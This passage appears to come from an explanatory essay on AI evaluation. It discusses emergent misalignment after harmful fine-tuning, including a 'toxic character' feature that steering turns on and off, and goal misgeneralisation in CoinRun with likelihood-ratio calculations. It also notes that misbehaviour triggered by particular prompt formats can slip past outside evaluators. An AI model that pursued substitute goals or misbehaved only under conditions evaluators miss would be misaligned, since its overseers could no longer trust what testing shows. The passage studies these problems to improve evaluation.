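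Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason why such habits spread and reverse so easily. They used a tool that splits a network's internal activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. One of these, associated with toxic characters, was active in every misaligned model they examined, whether the training had covered health, law or car repair. Strengthening this feature in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

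The dispute over Gato lacked this kind of intervention. If the network had stored its behaviour separately for each subject, changing one feature should not have altered its answers on so many subjects. However, the result concerns behaviour in a language model and doesn't show whether a robot policy shares motor skills between tasks.

### Which tests tell an evaluator something

A test is informative about an agent's goal only if agents with different goals would get different results. For CoinRun, the strength of the evidence is the ratio

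$$L = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{agent seeks the coin})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{agent runs right})}$$

An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right succeed equally often on the training levels, so the likelihood ratio $L$ is 1 and even a thousand successes there can't distinguish them. Suppose the coin-seeking agent gets the coin in 95% of altered levels, while the agent that runs right gets it in 55.5% of levels where the coin is placed at random. Ten successes in a row then favour coin-seeking by about 216 to 1. If the evaluator puts the coin well off the usual route, where an agent running right would find it only 5% of the time, two successes favour coin-seeking by 361 to 1.

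An agent may fail on a new level because it lacks the skill or because it is pursuing a substitute goal, and its score for the real goal alone cannot distinguish the two. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore scores the agent for the substitute goal as well. A low score for the real goal and a high one for the substitute indicate goal misgeneralisation, whereas low scores for both suggest that the skills failed. The method works only for substitutes that the evaluator has thought of.

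Tests on unrelated subjects can reveal whether habits carry over if their prompts also resemble the training data. If a model misbehaves in 0.4% of normal answers, an evaluator who samples 100 of them has a 33% chance of seeing at least one case. At the 25% rate that the Python template produced, a sample of that size would almost certainly include one. Developers are in the best position to write prompts that resemble the training data, because they know what it looked like. An outside evaluator who doesn't know could pass a model that misbehaves when a user asks for output in a particular format.

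If one agent both writes code and gives medical advice, an update meant to improve its programming can change its medical advice, and a company that retests only the programming product will miss this. If the company used a separate model for each job, flawed code in the coding model's training data could not affect what the medical model tells patients. Assessing a single agent use by use would therefore require retesting every use after each round of training. One successful correction can also improve the agent's conduct in all its uses, because they share the same weights.

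Two assistants fine-tuned from the same language model can both inherit a habit from its earlier training, so a clean test result for one is not independent evidence about the other. Most of the evidence that habits spread widely comes from data that researchers made harmful on purpose. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.
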